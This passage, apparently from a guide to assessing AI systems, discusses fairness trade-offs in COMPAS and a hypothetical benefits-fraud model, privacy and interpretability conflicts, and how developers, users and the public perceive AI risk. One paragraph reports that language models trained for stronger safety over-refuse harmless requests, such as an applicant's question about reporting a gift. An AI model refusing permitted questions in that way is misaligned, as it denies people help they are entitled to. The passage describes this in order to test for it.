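A combination that is arithmetically possible may still be impossible to achieve on real data, so Bell and colleagues searched five datasets for selections of people that met limits on all three measures. They found such a selection at every list length they tried for employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women differed by 4 percentage points. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent in rural areas and 9 per cent in urban ones. They also found none for a Ukrainian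 exam in which the gap between the sexes was only 6 points but the outcome was rare. This is a bad sign for fraud detection, where the outcome is even rarer.

Their search also used the true outcomes, which no model has in advance. It shows that fair selections often exist, but a developer might still be unable to train a model that finds them.

### What the arithmetic does not excuse

An assessor can use the formula to check whether a company is right to blame a disparity on these theorems. Suppose 80 of the city's 200 fraudulent applications come from seasonal workers and 120 from everyone else. If 1,960 seasonal workers and 7,840 other applicants are honest, the base rates of fraud are 3.9 and 1.5 per cent. With equal precision and equal false negative rates across the two groups, seasonal workers would have a false positive rate 2.7 times as high as other applicants. The model's actual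 ratio is six (15 per cent against 2.5).

If the model catches 90 per cent of the fraud in each group, its precision is 20 per cent for seasonal workers and 36 per cent for the others. The model therefore treats seasonal workers worse by both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, which no theorem requires.

The base rates also need checking. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affected precision, which Northpointe had relied on, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

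Even a correct dataset would have recorded arrests, which are an imperfect guide to crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that we have reliable figures for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. The same could happen in the city if its investigators have checked seasonal workers more closely than others. The theorems would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but neither side could use those records alone to show that the model treats people fairly.

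### Conflicts that depend on present methods

Most other conflicts between characteristics are less absolute. NIST mentions, for instance, that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

Differential privacy adds random noise to results. One person's record changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. An error of 14 is trivial in a count of 10,000 people, but it is 28 per cent of a count of 50.

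The loss of accuracy therefore falls mainly on small groups, whose treatment may be what an assessor wants to check. Suppose 50 honest applicants belong to a small refugee community and the model wrongly flags 5 of them, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. With the noise added, the count could easily be 19, suggesting a rate of 38 per cent, or minus 9. The assessor would learn almost nothing about whether the model is fair to this community.

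At a fixed ε, some noise is unavoidable, so this conflict is also partly mathematical, but the city can reduce it. If it pooled several years of records and the group grew to 500 people, the error would fall to about 3 per cent. Raising ε to 1 would achieve the same error for the original 50 people, but one person's record could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, instead of 1.1 times.

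Fairness can also conflict with privacy before anyone adds noise, because the city can't compare error rates between groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Disability and ethnicity are more sensitive to record than seasonal work, which is fairly harmless. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that suggest products or content, describes the same problem in a newer setting. Making these systems fairer often requires more detailed information about each user, which increases the risk of a leak. The survey calls for methods that correct bias with less sensitive data, so it evidently doesn't treat the conflict as permanent.

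Accuracy and robustness can conflict because a clue that helps on ordinary cases may be easy to manipulate. Suppose 40 of the city's 200 fraudulent files contain one unusually large payment, which is rare in honest files. A model that relies on this clue will do well on last year's files. Once fraudsters learn to split their payments, it may miss cases like those 40, while a model trained without the clue might still catch some of them. An assessor who tested both models only on last year's files would see that the second was less accurate, but would miss its possible advantage after fraudsters adapt.

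Explanations can reveal private information, particularly if they cite past cases. A letter telling an applicant that her file resembles that of the only other claimant on her street would reveal information about that neighbour. The city can avoid this by describing patterns that many people share, but this explains less about the individual decision. However, Rudin (2018) suggests in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that privacy problems may be easier to detect in a model people can understand.

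Openness can also conflict with security. If the city publishes the exact rules its model follows, fraudsters can use them to avoid detection. But secrecy also hides mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the calculation has little chance of noticing such an error.

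NIST's guidance recommends tailoring transparency to each person's role and knowledge. As a compromise, the city could show the whole model to an independent assessor and show each applicant the data it used about them, without publishing the cut-offs. Some conflict would remain, because applicants who compared their letters could probably work out a few of the rules.

### Is an understandable model less accurate?

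Many people assume that an opaque model predicts better than one a person can understand. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated this assumption in a call for proposals with a chart that had no units on its axes and, as Rudin pointed out, was not based on data.

Rudin calls it a "myth" that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for structured data, such as tables with columns for age and income. Her best-known example is a model of three if-then rules that used only age and the number of past crimes, and predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models made a bigger difference because it let the team find and correct errors in the data, and their most accurate models were ultimately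 simple ones.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put the program's accuracy at no more than about 65 per cent, roughly what people with no expertise in criminal justice achieve. A three-rule model may match it mainly because reoffending is hard to predict. The electrical grid example is better evidence, but it comes from only one project.

More recent work supports a narrower version of Rudin's claim. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, remain competitive with neural networks on data in tables, especially small tables. Deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful, but on tables they generally perform worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are harder to interpret than a single tree.

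*XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched the opaque models on two of them. So the older interpretable models were less accurate than they could have been, and newer methods have made up at least part of the difference.

The city's fraud records are in a table, so the city can reasonably ask the company to train an understandable model on the same files and report how the two models compare. Rudin allows that some applications might require an opaque model, although she had not come across one in high-stakes work. The city's language-model assistant may be such an application, since nobody would expect a short list of rules to answer applicants' questions in ordinary language.

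Opacity can also make fairness harder to judge. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the COMPAS scores and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk score, after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests. Rudin objected that a model that approximates COMPAS does not necessarily use the same factors, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used methods designed to separate causes from correlations, and concluded that race does cause higher scores. People could have settled at least part of this argument by reading the COMPAS model if it had been open.

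### Does fairness cost accuracy?

The older evidence points both ways. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward County data and found that the trade-off between fairness and public safety "can be large in practice". Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached the opposite conclusion in four other settings:

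- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of rented housing in San Jose, California;
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador;
- help for US teachers' crowdfunding requests that might go unfunded.

In each setting, a model ranked people or cases by need, and the programme could help only a fixed number. Rodolfa and colleagues compared recall, the share of those in need whom the programme would reach (1 minus the false negative rate). Before correction, recall was 50 per cent higher for white people than for others in the Kansas project, and the gap in El Salvador was as large as 250 per cent. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting.

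A plausible reason is that people near a cut-off have similar scores. Suppose a programme has 500 places and gives 50 of them to people who each have a 28 per cent chance of needing help, instead of to people with a 30 per cent chance. On average it reaches one fewer person in need, so precision falls by 0.2 percentage points.

This result doesn't transfer directly to the benefits model. The four programmes offered help, whereas the city's flags can lead to people losing their payments, and Rodolfa and colleagues note that false positives matter more when a decision is punitive. Rodolfa and colleagues also equalised only one measure, so they avoided the conflict that Chouldechova described. But the city's caseworkers can read only a limited number of files, which makes the problem similar to filling a fixed number of places.

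Adjusting cut-offs does not always make a model fairer. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one method of adjusting cut-offs across eight evaluations in areas such as lending, healthcare and education. The effect depended largely on how unequal the model's predictions were beforehand.

Narla measured the gap between groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction. Where the gap began above 20 percentage points, the adjustment narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, and the other 5 improved once Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the cut-offs on separate data. Where the gap began below 5 percentage points, the adjustment widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Four cases are too few to support a rule, but they are a good reason to measure the gap before trying to reduce it.

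Accuracy and fairness can also improve together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax in the United States, using 26 million house sales from 95 per cent of the country's counties. Assessors often have too little information to tell houses apart, so their estimates end up too close to the local average. Owners of cheap houses then pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones too little. When the researchers simulated adding more information about each property, accuracy improved in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99 per cent of the time.

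They show mathematically why a more accurate model is likely, but not guaranteed, to be fairer. For one common measure of fairness in taxation, and for two models with the same average bias, the gain in fairness is half the sum of the fall in squared error and the increase in the variance of the estimates. Better information usually lets a model spread its estimates more widely, so both quantities are usually positive. If the estimates bunched together instead, a more accurate model could be less fair.

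Property tax is a favourable case, because a perfectly accurate assessment would be fair by definition. But the reasoning applies more generally to systems that are not very good yet. If the benefits model mistakes irregular income for hidden income, adding monthly payslips might reduce both its overall errors and the number of seasonal workers it wrongly flags. It would also reduce privacy, since the city would hold more data on everyone. The need to explain results may be another obstacle. In a 2019 survey cited by Smith and colleagues, only 16 per cent of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, and one respondent in four mentioned the difficulty of explaining the results to taxpayers.

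Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and argue that studies of COMPAS are wrong to treat agreement with arrest records as accuracy. If those records exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, a fairness constraint may make predictions match the records less closely but actual behaviour more closely. They argue that a constrained system could even be better at predicting violent crime. The premise is reasonable, but without reliable data on who commits crimes, it is as hard to prove that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy as it is to measure how much it does.

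### Conflicts in language models

Language model researchers were slow to study these interactions. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology and reports that researchers there studied qualities in isolation until 2024, when they turned to conflicts between them. In one experiment that year, methods that improved either fairness or explainability did not reliably improve the other.

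*aiXamine* (2026), a later, larger comparison, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 language models. Stronger safety enforcement came with more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, if the city's assistant learned to refuse questions about how to conceal income, it might also refuse to tell an applicant whether she has to report a gift from her mother. An assessor can catch this by testing harmful and harmless questions on the same topic and reporting both refusal rates.

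A comparison of finished models can't prove that safety training caused the refusals, because the models differ in many other ways. Experiments that change the training are better evidence, and *Generalizing Trust* (2025) describes one in which a larger model learned from a smaller one. Fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs improved, but task performance declined slightly. Privacy, measured by how much training data an attacker could extract, got worse because larger models tend to memorise more.

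*aiXamine* also found that privacy was almost unrelated to the other qualities and that standard safety training did not capture it. The city therefore has little reason to expect good privacy from a company just because it advertises a high safety score.

Cutting costs can also make a model less robust. Developers often make a cheaper model by training it on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. *aiXamine* found that robustness collapsed when developers used only those answers and didn't separately correct the smaller model. If the company replaces the assistant's model with a cheaper or larger one, the city should repeat the robustness and privacy tests, even if the new model answers applicants' questions just as well.

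## Why do developers, deployers, users and affected people see different risks, and how far apart are they?

Trade-offs are harder to settle when the people involved disagree about how serious each risk is. In the benefits case they probably would, even if they all accepted the same test results. The software company can point to 95 per cent accuracy, the city treasurer to the 180 frauds the model catches, and a caseworker to flags that are mostly mistaken. An honest seasonal worker has a 15 per cent chance of being flagged. If caseworkers catch four in five mistaken flags, she has a 3 per cent chance of losing her payments. If she applies every year for ten years, and the years are independent, her chance of losing them at least once is 26 per cent.

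All these figures describe one model. The parties notice different figures because they come into contact with the model at different points, and they also differ in what they could lose, what their jobs require and what they value.

### What each party can observe

Epic, a company whose electronic records many US hospitals use, supplied them with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One measure of such a model's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital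 stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

The result looked even worse from the perspective of ward staff. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had about seven false alarms for every correct one.

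Epic and the Michigan researchers reported different numbers, unlike the two sides in the COMPAS dispute, who largely agreed on the numbers but argued about which mattered. Both could have been honest, because Epic had developed the model on records from other health systems and used billing codes to identify sepsis, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the study had not accounted for hospitals tuning the model before using it. In 2022, however, STAT News reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

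A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggested another reason for the disagreement. Some of the model's inputs, such as the tests and drugs doctors had ordered, could show that the doctors already suspected an infection. When the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors suspected an infection, the model did about as well as chance. A developer's statistics can therefore count a prediction as correct even when the doctor learns nothing new from it.

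Each party had only part of the evidence. Epic had plenty of data but wasn't on the ward. Nurses would have known about the false alarms, but they would have found it much harder to notice that the model missed most cases, because a missed case sets off no alarm. Few patients can have known the model existed. The hospital was best placed to combine this evidence, but it still needed a research team to do so.

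People who use AI regularly also overlook some risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 960 US adults, 93 per cent of whom already used generative AI. Each person read one of 24 short stories about a fictional chatbot, most of them based on real incidents. Half the participants read only what someone was using the chatbot for, and had to say what could go wrong. Of their answers, 28 per cent described poor output and 27 per cent made-up information. Very few mentioned how the developer had collected its data or the risk of malicious use, although both come up often in publicly reported incidents. The few participants who didn't use generative AI raised data collection more often, and concern about it may be part of why they don't use these tools.

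The stories usually cast the reader as the person using Waso. Li and colleagues admit this may have discouraged people from thinking about misuse, but it doesn't explain why so few mentioned data collection.

The participants were better at working out consequences. In one story, Waso leaves Kenya off a list of African countries beginning with K, and people foresaw wasted time and false beliefs. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with an allergy, and people foresaw injury. The researchers had written both stories to illustrate the same fault, a lack of common sense. Within each story, people tended to foresee the same harms whether or not the story revealed what had gone wrong. Users seem to understand how a mistake would harm them but know little about causes that arise before the system reaches them. Developers may well understand those causes but have little idea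 of the harm to users.

### What each party could lose, and what it has to answer for

Better information wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. The city, the company, a caseworker and an applicant could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the model flags too many people, because its errors affect them differently. Suppose an average fraud costs the city $4,000 a year, so that catching 180 of them saves it up to $720,000. Wrongly flagging the 98 honest applicants costs the city little by comparison, because it later pays them only what it already owed. By then an applicant may have missed her rent. The company collects its licence fee either way, unless it loses the contract over the errors. A caseworker might get into more trouble for letting through one notorious fraud than for stopping several honest claims.

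Jobs and contracts also affect which risks people pay attention to. The company answers to its customer, the city has to follow benefits law and account for public money, and the caseworker has procedures to follow and perhaps a target for the number of files cleared. The applicant has no professional duty to consider anybody else's risk. But people in the same role don't necessarily see the same risks.

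Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents. Each interview lasted half an hour and covered three hypothetical business dilemmas, which grew harder as the interviewer added facts. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers. The interviewer first added that customers use its schedules to help decide bonuses and promotions, and then that it favours people who will work irregular hours, which means it favours men, younger workers and people without children.

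Some interviewees focused mainly on the customer. They cared whether the use was legal and thought whoever used the tool was responsible for it. "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" one engineer asked. Others looked for a design solution, such as a setting the customer could change or a person who approved each decision. A third group appealed to morality beyond the law or company policy, like the product manager who said "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Most interviewees kept to one approach across the dilemmas. Technical staff leaned towards design solutions, while product managers split between focusing on the customer and appealing to ethics.

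Eleven interviews can't show how common each attitude is, and the categories are loose. The paper uses one engineering manager as an example of both design-centred reasoning and continued focus on the customer. Roberts and Zarrin recommend that future studies have more than one person code the answers. But the interviews suggest that an assessor could get very different answers about a risk from an engineer and a product manager at the same development company.

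### Are lay people wrong about risk?

Some disagreement would remain even if everybody had the same information and the same amount to lose, because people don't all mean the same thing by risk. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which he and his colleagues asked lay people and specialists in risk assessment to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the specialists put it 20th. Yet the same lay groups gave very low estimates of how many people nuclear power would kill in an ordinary year, so they weren't simply overestimating the deaths.

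The specialists' ratings closely followed expected deaths. Lay people also considered how much they dreaded a hazard, whether they could control their exposure, whether one accident might kill many people, and whether those who bore the risk also got the benefit. They worried more about hazards that were new or that they couldn't observe. The benefits model would worry lay people for several of these reasons, because an applicant can't opt out of it or watch it work, and she sees little of the money it saves.

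Some legal scholars regard much of this as error. Stephen Breyer, soon to be a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public misperceptions lead regulators to spend heavily on small risks. He wanted a small group of expert civil servants to set priorities instead. Cass Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that strong emotions make people neglect probability.

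Slovic argues that lay judgements contain mistakes but also sensible concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. He adds that experts also make a value judgement when they choose what to count. In an example he often used, US coal mining became safer over two decades when measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per miner. A mine owner and a miner might have reason to prefer different measures.

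The dispute is partly about which kind of disagreement is more common, and an assessor can often find that out in a particular case. An applicant who believes that the city wrongly stops half of all honest claims has her facts wrong, and hearing that the figure is 1 per cent may change her mind. But suppose the 98 honest people who lose their payments each year could be either a random selection or mostly the same seasonal workers every time. The number of wrongly stopped payments is the same in both cases, so someone who thinks the second is worse hasn't made an error, and a statistic shouldn't change her mind. It therefore helps to ask people separately how often they think a harm happens and how often they would accept it.

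It is also unclear how large the gap between experts and lay people was. Slovic's sample had only 15 specialists. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little good evidence that the two groups judged risk differently, partly because they often differed in other ways, such as age and sex. Surveys about AI have the same weakness.

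### How far apart are AI experts and the public?

The largest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. The public sample is nationally representative, but the expert sample represents only the experts who replied.

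| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

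The table as a whole is less one-sided than its first row, which made headlines. The two groups worried almost equally about inaccuracy and bias, which are close to two of NIST's trustworthiness characteristics. They differed most over whether AI would benefit them and the country. Self-interest could explain part of that difference, because people who work on AI have more reason than most to expect to profit from it.

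Experts also disagreed with each other. Among them, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is more than two-thirds the size of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

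These figures are now two years old, and Pew's newer survey covers only the public. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one, and about seven in ten thought it would make their personal information less secure. The questions differ too much from those of 2024 to show a trend. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 were more likely than everyone else to expect AI to harm society and themselves. This casts doubt on the idea that people fear AI because they haven't tried it.

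Pew's questions can't show whether the public sees more risk or cares more about the risks it sees. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tried to separate the two. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

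On average, the public rated risk at 35 and usefulness at −5, while the experts rated risk at 19 and usefulness at 15. The public's overall rating was −20 and the experts' was −4, so even the experts were slightly negative about this set of futures.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each rating contributed to a person's verdict:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × usefulness

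Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × usefulness

A 10-point increase in perceived risk goes with a fall of about 2 points in an expert's verdict and 3.6 points in a member of the public's. This fits Slovic's view that lay people weigh risk more heavily. But the public's average verdict was more negative almost entirely because the public expected more risk and less benefit, not because it weighted them differently. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2), or about −20, which is the verdict the public gave. The experts' equation puts less weight on risk, but its lower intercept offsets this.

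Part of the 15-point gap in perceived risk could reflect a difference in exposure, since the question was about personal risk. A computer scientist with a university post is less likely than most people to lose housing benefit because of a model's mistake, so the group that saw less risk may have been partly right.

The groups also overlapped a great deal. By a rough calculation from the published results, a randomly chosen member of the public would see more risk than a randomly chosen expert just under two-thirds of the time. Experts and the public largely agreed on which developments were better and which were worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average judgments of the 71 statements.

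Experts rated the risk of self-driving cars at −11, while the public rated it at 36. The two groups rated the risk of AI destroying many jobs almost equally (46 and 49), but the experts' verdict was 3 and the public's was −34, perhaps because experts thought the change would be worth it or that the jobs lost would be other people's. Experts saw more risk than the public in AI that "knows everything about me" (74 against 61). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a 13-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 47-point gap on self-driving cars almost certainly isn't.

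### Do practitioners and the public want different things?

People can agree about a risk and still choose differently when reducing it makes something else worse. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues studied these choices more directly in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). They recruited a census-matched sample of 743 US adults, 755 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI), and 175 practitioners whose work involved AI. After removing people who failed more than one attention check, they analysed responses from 516 of the US adults, 607 of the crowdworkers and 140 of the practitioners.

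Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample of adults, 76 per cent chose safety, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

The participants then rated seven of the values for systems that diagnosed patients, screened loan applicants, targeted advertisements or recommended films. After the researchers adjusted for personal background, practitioners rated six of the seven values as less important than the public did, by 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on the five-point answer scale is worth 0.25, so the typical difference was less than half a step. Changing the system often affected ratings more. The ratings for fairness and accountability each fell by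 0.18 when the question moved from bank loans to film recommendations. A survey about "AI" in general hides that variation, so its results are a poor guide to what people would say about a system that can stop their income.

Finally, the participants had to choose between conflicting values. Majorities in all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The public divided almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness. Across the groups, people tended to prefer performance in diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness in bank lending and advertising. Lending is the closest of the four to the benefits case, but a city can't safely assume that its applicants would choose the same way.

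Politics, gender and race explain part of the difference between the practitioners' ratings and the public's. Fifty-two per cent of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this explains about 27 per cent of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Women and Black respondents rated most of the values as more important than others did. Women made up 40 per cent of the practitioners and 52 per cent of the public, while Black respondents made up 2 per cent of the practitioners and 15 per cent of the public. These differences explain about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings.

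People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, so it is risky to guess what affected people want from what has happened to them. A person's group was a weak guide to their answers in general, since the type of system, the sample and personal background together explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in how important people rated each value.

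Two other limitations of the study are that it appeared before the release of ChatGPT and that it recruited 156 of its 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which is unlikely to have reached a cross-section of the industry.

### Who is exposed, and who should act?

A conflict of interest is most dangerous when the people who could reduce a risk aren't the ones who suffer from it. Economists call this moral hazard, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is widespread in AI. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous responses. The panel had 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

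The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, they rated each kind of actor from 1 to 5 on its vulnerability and on its responsibility for dealing with the risk. Users and affected people had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers had 3 or 4, mainly because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power and data usually had 2.

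Responsibility ratings showed the opposite pattern. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most risks. Affected people mostly had medians of 2 or 3. Deployers fell in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

Such a gap isn't unusual or necessarily wrong. Airline passengers are more exposed to a crash than the company that designed the plane, and nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation, mandatory standards, liability and enforcement give the responsible parties a reason to act. They argue that similar mechanisms for AI are new or missing, and that developers who slow down to be careful are at a competitive disadvantage.

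The panel agreed much more about extreme cases than moderate ones. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of the experts came within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent chose the median. Of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met this standard, compared with 14 per cent of those rated "moderately vulnerable". They also think better evidence could settle most arguments about who is vulnerable, whereas arguments about responsibility are largely about values, such as how much blame a supplier deserves for what its customers do.

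No sample of affected people took part. The panel judged on their behalf, and affected people may see their own vulnerability quite differently. There is some independent evidence on responsibility, because Li and colleagues asked their 960 participants who should address the potential harms of generative AI. In free-text answers, 49 per cent named government or regulators, 47 per cent named AI companies, and only 12 per cent named users. Almost 30 per cent wanted several parties to share the work. These answers largely matched the experts' conclusion, although most participants were users themselves and may have wanted to play down their own responsibility.

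The panel's severity estimates deserve more caution. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) at 10 per cent or more over the five years to 2030, assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12 per cent if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. But the experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do.

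### Experts are not developers, and the public is not the applicants

The samples in these surveys don't justify treating "expert" as "developer" or "public" as "affected person". The surveys therefore don't show that the software company will play down the risks of its model while the applicants exaggerate them.

The answer depends heavily on which experts you ask. Pew's conference speakers were mostly optimistic, while the Delphi panel of risk specialists saw a serious chance of disaster from most of the risks it considered. Brauner's academics thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years, rating the likelihood at −76, while the public was far less sure, at −20. An expert in any of these samples might never have built or sold a product. In Pew's data, the experts at private companies are the closest to developers. They had more confidence in companies than the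 experts at universities did, but they too may do research far removed from fraud detection.

"The public" is just as poor a stand-in for the people a system affects. If 5 per cent of a city's adults claim housing benefit, a representative survey of 1,000 adults will include about 50 of them, and the margin of error on their answers will be about 14 percentage points either way. About ten of the 50 will be seasonal workers, too few to say anything useful about them. Most of the other 950 will be taxpayers for whom the model is only a way of saving money, and some may well favour it more than the city does.

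The applicants also differ from one another. A pensioner with a steady income runs little risk of a mistaken flag, and might welcome strict checks if she thinks fraud uses up money meant for people like her. An honest seasonal worker is six times as likely to be flagged as other honest applicants. Averaging their views would produce a mild opinion that perhaps neither holds.

Deployers are largely missing from this research. None of these surveys sampled hospital managers, bank executives or city officials, who decide whether to use a system and how much risk to accept. The surveys do include users, but mainly people who use chatbots for themselves. Caseworkers and nurses are in a different position because they have to act on a model's output about somebody else.

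In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (2023), Kuo and colleagues came closer to comparing how different parties saw a single system. They studied a tool already used to decide who should get scarce housing, and spoke to the county workers who operated it, staff at organisations whose work depended on it, and people without homes. They used comic strips to explain the system's purpose, data, design and use, which let people with no knowledge of AI criticise specific choices, including what the tool was designed to predict. The study was too small to measure how far apart the groups were, and it didn't include the tool's developers.

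## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

A hypothetical hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, about 1,000 of whom return in an emergency within 30 days. Nurses can catch some problems early by phoning patients soon after they go home, but they have time for only 3,000 calls a year. Doctors currently choose which patients the nurses phone. A company offers a tool that ranks all discharged patients by their risk of an emergency return, so that nurses can call the patients at highest risk first.

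Several published methods could guide the hospital's assessment. NIST's map and measure functions cover most of the steps. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is a joint standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, it keeps the clause structure of the general risk standard, ISO 31000, and adds guidance on AI. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), concentrates on effects on people and society.

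The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, starts from human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canadian federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The framework for US bank examiners came out on 4 November with the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The hospital can borrow from any of these, whether or not a law requires it to use one.

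### Purpose and context

The hospital's assessment team first writes down what the tool is for, in terms specific enough to test. Each morning the tool ranks the adults who went home the day before, and nurses use the ranking to decide whom to phone within two days. A purpose such as "better follow-up" would be too vague to test. The team also lists uses it does not intend, such as deciding who is well enough to leave. ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for intended and unintended uses, and another for the places and languages in which the system will operate. Language matters at this hospital because 2,000 of its patients need an interpreter.

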